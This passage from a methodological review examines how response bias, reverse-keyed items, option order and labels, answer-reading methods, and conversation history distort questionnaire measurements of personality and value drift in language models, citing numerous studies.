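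These percentages describe what makes one model's scores differ from another's. They don't mean that a model bases 84% of each answer on bias. The bias share can be high because bias varies a lot between models or because their traits hardly vary, and in this sample the models' trait estimates were close together, near the midpoint of the scale. A model that ignores the statements gets a trait estimate exactly at the midpoint. For example, if it answers 4 to everything, both means are 4, so its trait estimate is 3 and its bias estimate is 1.

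Other evidence suggests that models differ little in their Big Five scores. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were so strongly correlated (0.92 or more) that they were nearly indistinguishable. When models differ this little, even a moderate bias can affect a comparison more than the traits themselves do.

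Models may still have distinctive judgements. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete a word is or how strongly people associate it with one gender. They asked for each rating five times, which let them separate four sources of variation: what all models agree on, each model's general lean towards high or low ratings, its own view of specific words, and noise. Models' own views of specific words accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for gender association. The Big Five items may be a poor way to find such differences, because many of them, such as "I like to go to parties", assume a human life.

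### Why reverse-keyed items lower reliability

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting its alpha, the index of consistency, but this is weak evidence when the respondent is a model. Meyer and colleagues calculated the average correlation between items, on which alpha depends, for the Big Five scales and for 24 measures of risk-taking, which included both questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between two lotteries. Tasks can also have a kind of reverse-keyed item. If the risky lottery is option B in some problems and option A in others, a respondent who likes risk can be distinguished from one who simply prefers B, because only the first has to switch letters.

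Across the 29 measures, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, so it almost entirely predicted how consistent the models would look on a scale. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good to excellent. On balanced scales, the average correlation was about zero.

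The equation explains why. Two forward-keyed items share both the trait and the bias, so they rise and fall together across respondents even if the trait is the same for everyone. After flipping, a reverse-keyed item still shares the trait with them, but the bias pushes it the other way. With many items, of which a share p is reverse-keyed, the systematic variance of the score is

trait variance + (1 − 2p)² × bias variance

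Suppose bias makes up 85% of the systematic differences between models and 12% of those between people, and the variance of a scale with no reversed items is 100 in both groups. Reversing items then removes much more of the apparent consistency in models than in people. Reversing a quarter of the items reduces the variance to about 36 for models and 91 for people, and reversing half reduces it to 15 and 88.

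Alpha can even become negative, and on one task it reached −0.52. If respondents differ only in bias, each item on a balanced ten-item scale correlates positively with the four other items keyed the same way and negatively with the five keyed the opposite way. The negative correlations then slightly outweigh the positive ones.

People's consistency also declined as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, though the correlation was much weaker, at −0.41. Psychologists have long debated whether reversed items make a questionnaire less valid, since some respondents misread them. *True or False* (2024) found that agreement bias made scales without reversed items worse at predicting other outcomes, and it recommends balanced scales built from pairs of opposite items. The case for balanced scales is stronger for models, because they have more agreement bias than people do.

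This matters for the Schwartz questionnaires, which have no reverse-keyed items. In a study of models, a high alpha for the PVQ could mean that the models have coherent values, or only that some models rate every portrait higher than others do. Meyer and colleagues didn't test any value questionnaires, so the size of the problem for these questionnaires is unknown.

### Size, commercial models and negated statements

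Model size made little difference to the bias among the 46 open models. The correlation between the strength of the bias, regardless of direction, and the logarithm of the number of parameters was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was not statistically significant for any trait.

The commercial models showed less bias than the open models, but the difference was statistically significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias was about as large as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as large for openness and extraversion. On a combined index over personality and risk measures, the average person scored 0.09, the commercial models averaged 0.23 and the open models 0.48. The bias was larger on the risk measures than on the Big Five, possibly because the training data contain more material about personality tests.

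These figures are more relevant to a study of drift in a current commercial model. They suggest a smaller bias than one might expect from the headline percentages, but still one too large to ignore. Meyer and colleagues treat the commercial results as descriptive because ten models are too few to support firm conclusions about commercial models as a group.

Another objection is that the models may misread reverse-keyed items, because these often contain a negation, which language models sometimes handle badly. A model that overlooked the "not" in "I do not worry" would rate it as highly as "I worry", and the equation would count this as bias. The researchers therefore recalculated the Big Five correlations using only reverse-keyed items without a negation. The correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, far too little to make any of them negative. They also note that the usual pattern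 appeared on the Barratt scale of impulsiveness, where only one of 30 items contains an explicit negation.

Models may still fail to recognise opposites that contain no negation, such as worrying and keeping one's cool. But if that were the only problem, a model's answers to the two statements should be unrelated, and the correlation across models would be near zero. Correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 require something that pushes both answers in the same direction.

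### Whether "acquiescence" is the right name

Researchers first looked for acquiescence, the tendency to agree, in models because it is common in people. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turned 176 questions from American opinion surveys into yes/no questions. For example, "Do you think this country is more united or more divided?" became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united?" People tend to answer "yes" more often after such a change. The nine models tested, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, showed no consistent human-like pattern across this and four other survey biases, and the models changed their answers in response to typing errors that don't affect people.

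Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objects that "wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous because it isn't always clear whether "yes" means agreement. He tested five newer models on nine classification tasks with legal texts, seven in English and one each in German and Polish, using about 38,000 question variations per model. The neutral version offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void" for a clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

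In English, the plain yes/no version produced between 31% and 203% more answers against the first option than the neutral version. GPT-4o, for instance, chose the second option 1,265 times in the neutral version but answered "no" 2,145 times in the plain yes/no version. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Braun concludes that in English the models have a bias towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

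Braun's counts for the "disagree" questions don't support the last part of that conclusion very well. In these questions, "no" stands for the first option, but he compares the number of "no" answers with how often the models had chosen the second. All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first option. Treating the "agree" and "disagree" questions as forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items removes the need for the neutral version. A consistent model that says "yes" to 40% of the "agree" questions should say "yes" to 60% of the "disagree" questions, so the two percentages should average 50%.

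| Model (English tasks) | "Yes" to "do you agree" | "Yes" to "do you disagree" | Average minus 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | +13 points |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | +10 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | +14 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −1 point |

By this calculation, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma agreed with most of the statements, so their results might be explained by overlooking the "dis" in "disagree". The same mistake can't explain the results for Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B, because it would have pushed them below 50%. The apparent preference for "no" in the plain questions could partly be a preference for the first option in the neutral version, where its position never changed. The same data show a lean towards "yes" or "no" depending on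 the comparison, so Braun's study is better evidence that wording matters than that models tend to say "no".

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no" when answering yes/no questions about logic. This fits the bias in the 56 models, which also ran in both directions. If training had taught all of them to be agreeable, most should err in the same direction.

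"Acquiescence" fits only the models that lean towards agreement. It doesn't fit the risk tasks, because a model that always picks the lottery labelled B isn't agreeing with anything. Meyer and colleagues' term, "directional response bias", is clumsier but doesn't imply a cause. A positive value on a rating scale could come from a tendency to favour agreement, high numbers or one end of the list, and using opposite statements alone cannot distinguish these causes.

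### From differences between models to drift in one model

A drift study compares one model with itself, and bias may account for a different share of the change in that model than of the differences between models. If 50 models had identical traits but each had its own fixed bias, bias would explain all of the differences between them. It wouldn't explain change in any one model, because a fixed bias cancels out when a model is compared with itself. Bias could also cause change without explaining any of the initial differences, if the models started with the same bias and acquired different ones as their conversations went on.

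The experiments by Meyer and colleagues cannot distinguish between these possibilities. In their main test, they presented each item in a new chat and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the replies, to zero. In another version, they kept the earlier items visible, and reverse-keyed items reduced consistency about as much as before. But that context contained only the questionnaire, without a user or any other topic. A model's bias was consistent within one questionnaire, which makes a fixed bias somewhat more plausible, at least as long as nothing else in the context changes.

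No study seems to have estimated this bias from opposite items at several points of one conversation. The closest experiment used judgments instead of personality items. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. Each model judged every test item in an empty chat and again after 5 to 50 earlier questions. In some chats 90% of the earlier answers were "yes", and in others 90% were "no". No user had expressed an opinion, so any shift came from the earlier exchanges.

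On average, the history changed the probability of an answer by about five percentage points, and according to Temkit the verdicts moved towards the answers already in the conversation. Five earlier answers had as much influence as fifty. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model was initially undecided. A history of "no" answers had about one and a half times the effect of a history of "yes" answers, and even an evenly mixed history moved the verdicts towards "no".

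Two problems make the result less certain. The paper describes the average shift as being towards the history but reports it as negative, although its formula counts shifts towards the history as positive. Also, about 7% of the replies could not be classified, and the effect nearly vanishes under the least favourable assumption about them.

If rating scales react in the same way, a shift of five percentage points would amount to 0.2 points on a scale where "no" is 1 and "yes" is 5. This conversion is crude, but 0.2 is within the range of score changes that *Do AI Personas Grow?* found in simulated characters after a life event. Since the effect was the same after 5 and 50 answers, it might largely cancel out in a comparison of message 10 with message 200, but not in a comparison of an empty chat with message 200. A researcher who uses an empty chat as the baseline could therefore mistake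 the effect of having any history for drift.

Temkit recommends a new context for each item. A drift study can't do that, because it tests the effect of the context. Even if each item is asked on a separate copy of the conversation, the model's earlier replies, such as a long run of refusals, can still influence its answer. The strength of that influence may vary, since *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how models' own answers affect their later ones, found that the internal causes differ between models, releases of a model and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation).

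Studies that repeat questionnaires tend to report scores that mix trait and bias. In *Stable Personas*, models rated themselves on a 12-item index of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), scored from 0 to 36. When they played characters with strong symptoms, their average score rose by only 0.20 between turns 6 and 18. This could mean that neither the trait nor the bias changed, or that two changes cancelled out. The same study gives a reason to suspect some bias. In single-turn tests, models without an assigned character gave themselves 14.7 points on average, while observers who rated their texts gave them 2.2. This gap could come from a general tendency to choose higher ratings or from poor self-description, and a total score can't separate the two.

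*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, came closer to having the necessary data. They gave models the 44-item BFI, which includes reverse-keyed items, in 250 different orders, with and without the earlier questions in the context. Their main results are trait averages and the spread of answers to each question. The averages hide part of the bias because the reverse-keyed items are flipped before averaging, and the spread shows that answers moved but not whether answers to opposite items moved together.

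Researchers could test directly whether a model's answering style follows its own earlier replies, using mostly existing materials. They could take many long conversations, some with mostly compliant replies and some with mostly refusals, and copy each one as it stood at message 10 and at message 200. The model would then rate the same items in every copy, with at least 24 forward-keyed and 24 reverse-keyed items per trait, as in the IPIP-NEO-300. If the mean ratings for both kinds of item rose together after compliant conversations and fell together after refusals, the model's answering style would be following its earlier replies.

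## Experiments that change the order, labels and setting of the answer options

To find out whether a model favours agreement, high numbers or one end of the list, researchers keep the statement and change the options.

### One item in four versions

Each answer option has a text, a label (such as "A" or "1") and a position in the list, but only the text carries meaning. A model that replies with a letter has to link the letter to the text beside it, which researchers call symbol binding. If the link is weak, the reply depends largely on how probable the letter is regardless of the text.

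Suppose an item asks how accurately "Love to help others" describes the model, with five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". The table shows the first and last options in four versions of the item, and the answers of three imaginary models. One answers based on content and always picks "very accurate", one always picks the first option, and one always picks the letter A.

| First option | Last option | Goes by content | Always picks the first | Always picks "A" |
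|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Very accurate | E. Very inaccurate | very accurate | very accurate | very accurate |
| A. Very inaccurate | E. Very accurate | very accurate | very inaccurate | very inaccurate |
| E. Very accurate | A. Very inaccurate | very accurate | very accurate | very inaccurate |
| E. Very inaccurate | A. Very accurate | very accurate | very inaccurate | very accurate |

The three models look identical on the first version alone. Adding the second identifies the two that ignore content, but doesn't distinguish them from each other, because the label A is still at the top. Distinguishing them requires a version with the letters in reverse order.

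Numbers are more complicated because they have a usual meaning. A researcher can test position by reversing the list but keeping 5 as "very accurate", or test the direction of the scale by redefining 5 as "very inaccurate". A model can fail the second test because it tends to choose high numbers or because it still uses 5 to mean agreement despite the new definition. Opposite statements help distinguish these causes too. A model that favours high numbers answers 5 to both, while one that keeps the usual meaning answers 5 to "Love to help others" and 1 to "Take no time for others".

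### Reversed options in early models

Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, proposed that a personality score should count as reliable only if it stays the same when the options are reversed. They gave about 1,000 Big Five items to models not trained as chat assistants. One model, GPT-NeoX-20B, chose "very accurate" for 98.9% of the items. Its openness score was 3.38 in the original order and 2.62 in the reversed order, equally far above and below the midpoint of 3. A model that always picks option A would produce this pattern, and its score of 3.38 would reflect only the share of openness items that are forward-keyed, about 60%.

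Song and colleagues found that when reversing the order of the answer options made no difference, the models were giving the same answer to every statement. Researchers therefore need to check both that answers stay the same across the two orders and that they change with the content of the statements.

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, tested ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models on the IPIP-NEO-300. They used three prompts from earlier studies, with lettered options, numbered options or just a scale from 1 to 5, and reversed the order of the options or scale in each. Reversing the lettered options lowered ChatGPT's average over the five trait scores from 4.28 to 4.01, and the smallest Llama model's from 3.65 to 2.96.

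The results with numbered options are harder to interpret. Reversing the numbers changed the 13-billion-parameter Llama model's openness score from 2.11 to 3.81 and its neuroticism score from 2.47 to 3.55. For all five traits, the new score is within 0.1 of 6 minus the old one. If the scores record agreement, the model gave nearly the same numbers under both definitions, regardless of what they meant. If the researchers didn't convert the numbers after the reversal, it had almost no effect on the model's agreement. ChatGPT's scores on the plain 1-to-5 scale show a similar mirror pattern. Researchers who reverse a numbered scale should therefore keep the raw answers and check the conversion.

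The significance tests leave some doubt about whether option order affects the results. Gupta and colleagues describe their main tests of option order as comparing the three reversed prompts, which differ in wording, with one another rather than comparing each prompt with its own reversal. For ChatGPT, they also compared every pair of prompts, and nearly all pairs differed significantly.

The largest early study used survey questions instead of personality items. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US government survey covering topics such as education, income and health insurance. They presented the answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders for long questions and OpenAI's models. They measured each model's A-bias, which is how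 much more often it picked "A" than it would by chance. A model that picks A 80% of the time across both orders of a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It persisted when the option labelled A moved to other positions, so it was at least partly a preference for the letter.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all the orders. The answers of models without chat training were split almost evenly between the options, as if chosen at random. Chat-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison. The survey asked about things a model does not have, such as income and health insurance, so a model has little basis for any particular answer. Personality items may be different, since training can favour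 some self-descriptions over others.

Tjuatja and colleagues found that two older models, both from the Llama 2 family, showed larger order effects on questions they answered more confidently. The correlations between uncertainty and the size of the effect were −0.85 and −0.78. This makes sense if a model is confident because it nearly always picks the same position or letter.

### How large the effects are in newer models

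Small models still show large order effects. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of models that imitate demographic groups, reversing the response scale changed Phi-3-mini's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The study gives the model's small size (3.5 billion parameters) as a possible reason.

Recent larger models are usually more stable. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which examines how models change their verdicts during a conversation, asked each question 33 times, 21 with the answer options in one order and 12 in the other. All 33 answers were identical for 82.7% of question-model pairs. Listing an option first raised its share of the answers by only 2.1 percentage points on average, and changing which letter stood for which verdict made no difference.

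That average includes some large effects. Changing the order of the options within later probes clearly shifted the answers in 20 of 90 comparisons, mostly for one model, GPT-5 mini. It moved towards the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly, but towards the last option by 23.3 points in yes/no questions and by 12.9 points in forced choices. So a model may not have one fixed position preference that a researcher could measure once and subtract in every format.

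*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* also tested whether the layout of an earlier question affects later answers, which matters more for drift. The researchers replayed conversations with the options of the first question reversed and the model's original answer left in place. This clearly changed the later results in 5 of 60 comparisons, by at most 8.5 points. Using a different order in the probe than in the first question clearly changed the results in 4 of 60, by at most 6.4 points. In these questions the model judged things other than itself, so the effects on self-descriptions may be larger or smaller.

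Order effects can also shrink when researchers combine many answers. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI rewriting alters people's messages, listed its options from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" and then in reverse. Its summary score was 0.570 in the original order and 0.584 in the reversed one, although the detailed results showed some effect of position.

### The same item asked twice

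A model's answer to an item can change even when the options and the conversation stay the same. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) collected data on how often this happens as a by-product of their study, *The Pinocchio Dimension*. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including recent versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to find differences between models that appear across questionnaires. The largest was how far a model described itself as having inner experiences such as feelings, mental images and inner speech. They sent each item as a separate request, required a single whole number in reply, and set the temperature to 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the replies.

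Three items appeared twice in the same questionnaire, with exactly the same prompt and answer options and no conversation in between. Of the 139 pairs of usable answers, 70.5% matched. The first and second answers correlated at 0.55 after adjusting for differences between the items. The three items came from two anxiety questionnaires with four-point scales, and finer scales may produce fewer exact matches because they have more options.

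Another 35 statements appeared in two questionnaires with the same answer scale. Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 35 statements, once for each appearance, and the two averages correlated at 0.915 across the 50 models. This is much higher than 0.55, but random changes to single answers largely cancel out in an average over 35 statements. A model's general preference for high or low numbers would also make its two averages similar, so the result shows that the average is repeatable but not that it measures only a trait.

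The archive also contains 19 statements that appeared with two different scales, but the study gives no agreement figure for them. Such answers are difficult to compare even if the respondent is consistent. When both scales are converted to run from 0 to 1, the middle of a five-point scale is 0.5, but a four-point scale offers only 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A model that moves from the middle option to the nearest one on the four-point scale therefore shifts by 0.17, or about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Changing the scale between two probes could easily make a model appear to drift.

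### Three ways to read the answer

*QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, distinguishes three ways to obtain an answer. The researcher can let the model write freely and then classify the text, force it to output one of the permitted options, or read the probabilities it assigns to the options.

Researchers who use probabilities usually take them from the first token of the reply. This works if the model begins with the answer, but chat models often begin with words such as "I" or "My answer is". Suppose "I" has a probability of 97%, "A" 2% and "D" 1%. Rescaling only the letters to add up to 100% gives 67% for A and 33% for D, but the full reply might still be "I would choose D". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities do not match the text answers of chat-trained models. In *Look at the Text* (2024), text answers generally scored better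 than first-token answers on exam questions.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison for newer models. Ten open-weight models predicted how people with given characteristics would answer political surveys, producing 32 million answers. Each question's answer options appeared with or without letters, and in the original or reversed order. The table shows how well the answers agreed across these four versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

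| How the answer was read | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| The same, with only valid options allowed | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Probabilities after a fixed opening phrase | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Forced output of one option | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Written reasoning, then forced output | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Free text, then classified | 0.54 | 0.76 |

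Forced output and classified free text were the most robust, while first-token probabilities changed considerably with the layout even in the larger models. Robust answers are not always more accurate. Forced output matched people's actual answers significantly better than first-token probabilities in the three surveys about voting, but not in the one survey with a five-point scale, which is the closest to a personality questionnaire. Classified free text still has order effects, because the model that classifies it sees a list of options.

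A better method of reading the model's answers also doesn't remove the general bias, since Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern with forced output and with token probabilities.

In a drift study, the method of reading answers can make a model's score change even when its answer doesn't. A model might reply "4" at message 10 but "I'd say 4" at message 200, because the conversation has become more chatty. A first-token reading at message 200 would then rely on the few percent of probability left on the valid options, even though both full replies contain a 4. Researchers who use this method should also record the total probability of all valid options and doubt the reading if that total drops.

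Forced output avoids this problem but hides refusals. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked models to answer as themselves without forcing a valid number, about 7% of the answers were missing or unusable. If a model answered an item early in a conversation but would decline it later, forced output would replace the refusal with a number, and researchers would miss the change.

### Asking in both orders and averaging

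The usual remedy for order effects is to ask each item in both orders and average the answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the scale for half of the answers it collected to each question, and *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) prepared every PVQ and BFI prompt in two versions. The second paper also dropped letters and numbers and had the model reply with a phrase such as "Somewhat like me", so the model could not favor a particular letter or number. Five options can be arranged in 120 orders, so testing them all would take many more prompts, and most of those orders would be confusing for a scale of agreement.

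Averaging the scores from both option orders works well if the order effect is symmetric. Suppose a model's content-based answer is 4.0 at message 10, and its preference for the first option moves the average rating by 0.4. It scores 4.4 when "agree" comes first and 3.6 when "agree" comes last. By message 200, the content-based answer has fallen to 3.5 and the order effect has grown to 0.7, so the scores are 4.2 and 2.8. A researcher who put "agree" first in both probes would measure a fall of only 0.2, while averaging the two orders gives the correct fall of 0.5, from 4.0 to 3.5.

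In another conversation, the model answers 4 in both orders at message 10. At message 200 it picks the first option regardless of content, so it answers 5 in one order and 1 in the other. The average falls from 4 to 3, which makes the model look more moderate even though it no longer has a stable answer.

| | "Agree" first | "Agree" last | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric effect, message 10 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
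| Symmetric effect, message 200 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Stable answer, message 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| No stable answer, message 200 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The last column shows the problem, so a researcher should report it next to the average. When half the difference is 2, the largest possible value on a five-point scale, an average of 3 gives no information about the trait. This may also explain the near-random answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues obtained after averaging. Single answers also vary by chance, so it's best to ask each question several times in each order before treating a difference as an order effect.

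Averaging the scores from the original and reversed versions of a question cancels some preferences but not others, depending on what the researcher reverses. If the option texts change places but A stays at the top, averaging cancels a symmetric preference for the first position or for the letter A. If the list is reversed but 5 still means "very accurate", a preference for the number 5 remains in the average because it favors "very accurate" in both versions.

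### Reversing the scale for half of the items

Reversing the scale once for all items takes half as many probes as asking everything twice, but it only changes the direction of the bias and does not separate it from the trait. If a model's answers are biased towards high numbers, the reversal shifts them towards disagreement. After conversion, every item is too low by the same amount instead of too high. Meyer and colleagues included such a reversal among ten combinations of scale direction, reading method and context. Across all ten, the correlation between a scale's share of reverse-keyed items and its apparent consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

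Their untested proposal is to reverse the answer scale for only half of the items. For example, suppose a model rates two benevolence portraits from the PVQ. Its benevolence stays at 4.5 on the six-point scale, but its bias toward high numbers grows from 0.5 to 1.0 points during the conversation. With the usual scale, its average rating rises from 5.0 to 5.5. With the reversed scale, a benevolence of 4.5 corresponds to 2.5, which the bias raises to 3.0 and later to 3.5. These ratings convert back to 4.0 and 3.5.

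| Scale direction | Score at message 10 | Score at message 200 | False change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual for both portraits | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversed for both portraits | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Reversed for one portrait | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The third row gives the correct result with no more probes than an ordinary questionnaire. Unlike centring, the method would also preserve a real rise in all ten values. The same portrait should stay reversed throughout, so that any difference between the two portraits cancels when the researcher compares the two points in time. But the method works only if the model follows the reversed scale. If it answers as though 6 still meant "very much like me", the conversion turns strong agreement into strong disagreement, and the average of the two portraits ends up near the middle of the scale whatever the model's values are.

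## Studies that give questionnaires inside a conversation

Most experiments with reversed statements and reordered options present each item in an empty chat. Fewer studies put a conversation in the model's context first, and they differ in what they use as the conversation. In some, the earlier turns are about ordinary subjects, while in others they are items from the same questionnaire, so the model can copy its earlier ratings.

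### Values after a chat about something else

In 2024, Kovač and colleagues gave the PVQ-40 to 21 models after short simulated chats on five unrelated topics. They listed the six answer options in random order, labelled them A to F, and took the most probable letter as the answer.

The researchers calculated two kinds of stability, both as correlations. Ipsative stability measures whether one respondent ranks the ten values in the same order after two different chats. Rank-order stability measures whether respondents keep the same order relative to each other on one value. For the second measure, each model played 60 of Tolkien's characters in turn, and the researchers checked whether, for example, Gandalf still scored above Gollum on benevolence after a chat on another topic.

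Without a character to play, the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had an ipsative stability of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for the largest Llama 2 chat model. When Mixtral played the characters, its rank-order stability was 0.43. Rank-order stability in a group of people from age 20 to age 28 is 0.66, so the order of the characters changed more when the topic changed than the order of the young adults did over eight years.

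Kovač and colleagues then lengthened Mixtral's conversations from 3 to 43 messages. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15, while ipsative stability hardly changed. These figures compare conversations of equal length on different topics, not the beginning and end of one conversation. The researchers came closer to measuring drift in a further analysis, where they estimated a neutral profile by giving Mixtral the questionnaire with no character and no conversation. The characters' profiles moved towards this neutral profile as the conversations grew longer.

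A change in answering style is an unlikely explanation. The researchers centred the scores, which removes any uniform bias. If the ratings had become random, each character's own ranking of the ten values would have become unstable too. More likely, the model gradually stopped playing the characters, which made them so similar that small disturbances could change their order. But the test covered only one model.

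*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found the same return to the default in seven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The models played eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and the boastful hunter Gaston, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from no history to the full text, and asked the same questions after each cut. To measure the Big Five, they interviewed the character and had a second model score its answers from 1 to 5.

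Over the rounds, the characters' trait scores moved away from their reference values and towards those of the same model without a character. The change was stronger when the user set ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon, than when the user interviewed the character about itself. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

The tested models never chose a number, so how they use a rating scale can't explain this result. The judge model could have its own biases. One of the researchers checked 250 of its ratings across all the study's tasks, and their agreement with the judge was 0.65 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Assigned characters faded both in the lettered ratings studied by Kovač and colleagues and in the free answers studied by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, so the fading doesn't seem to depend on one format.

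In an experiment in *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a framework for steering models' values, researchers told two models, one of them Gemma-3-27B, to express benevolence at a strength of either +2 or −2. They gave this instruction at the first turn, with no further steering for 100 turns, and tested the models with a value questionnaire called the GPV. Scores drifted towards neutral under both settings, slightly faster under the negative one. A uniform bias would have moved both scores in the same direction, so it can't be the main cause. A growing habit of giving moderate answers is harder to rule out, because it would also bring the two scores together.

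### When the earlier turns are questionnaire items

Tosato and colleagues studied a different kind of history in PERSIST, their framework for testing how much personality scores vary. Their models answered questionnaire items one at a time, with the earlier items and answers kept in the context. Each answer had to be a single digit from 1 to 5. The questionnaires were the BFI and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers used 250 question orders and set the temperature to zero.

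Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers had a standard deviation above 0.3, which is the standard deviation for a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth. If two single answers vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.42, which is larger than any of the average shifts in *Do AI Personas Grow?*. A researcher who asks several items in one chat should therefore keep them in the same order at every probe.

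Tosato and colleagues rewrote the items to suit language models, for example replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied about as much as before. Letting models reason before they answered usually increased the variation. A researcher who turns reasoning on between two probes could therefore mistake the extra variation for instability caused by the conversation.

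The researchers isolated the effect of the history by comparing models that saw their earlier answers with models that received each item alone. Question order can't affect answers to a single item, so they used 100 paraphrases of each item instead. The history made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones.

The evidence for the larger models is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. A signed-rank test on only four models cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so the test must have used more data points, probably individual questions. All four models also belong to the Llama and Qwen families. The conversation history contained no user with a problem to solve and no topic apart from the questionnaire, so the result provides little evidence about whether ordinary conversation makes large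 models more consistent.

Answering style could explain much of the variation in PERSIST. If a high rating at the start raises all later ratings, changing the question order will change the scores even if the trait stays the same.

### Copying earlier answers

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether models follow the answers already in a conversation. Seven models, including GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three Llama models, rated 120 Big Five items on a scale lettered A to E. The researchers compared ratings for items asked alone with ratings for items asked in one continuous chat.

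Models usually answered more consistently when they could see their earlier answers in the chat. Across three orders of the answer options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same score to 45% of the items when it received them alone and to 91% when it could see its earlier answers. But across three wordings of the instructions, the share of items it scored the same fell from 52.5% to 32.5% when it could see them. The chat history also changed the trait scores, most strongly in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, so a model can become more consistent and still describe itself differently than it would in an empty chat.

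Sandhan and colleagues tested how much the visible answers mattered by rewriting the history so that the model appeared to have answered C, the middle option, to every earlier item. Models normally chose C for only two or three of the 120 items. With the rewritten history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to C completely.

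The effect of such copying on a score follows from the equation for response bias. Suppose a model replaces a share *c* of its answers, chosen without regard to content, with one rating that it copies from the history. On a balanced questionnaire, the copied rating changes the forward and reverse means equally, so it cancels out of the trait estimate. Only the remaining answers still carry the trait:

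new trait estimate − midpoint = (1 − *c*) × (old trait estimate − midpoint)

In the two GPT models, *c* was about a quarter. At that rate, an agreeableness score of 4.6 would fall to 4.2 and a neuroticism score of 1.8 would rise to 2.1, whichever number the model copied. The model's personality would seem to become more average. This is another kind of false drift that balanced items do not remove, although the bias estimate would usually change too, which would be a warning sign.

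The planted history was extreme, since real answers vary and give the model no single letter to repeat. Copying could also have the opposite effect in a drift study and hide a real change. If the first probe stays in the conversation and the researcher later repeats the same items, the model can copy its earlier ratings. Sandhan and colleagues didn't test this case. Asking each item in a separate copy of the conversation, then discarding that copy, prevents both problems.

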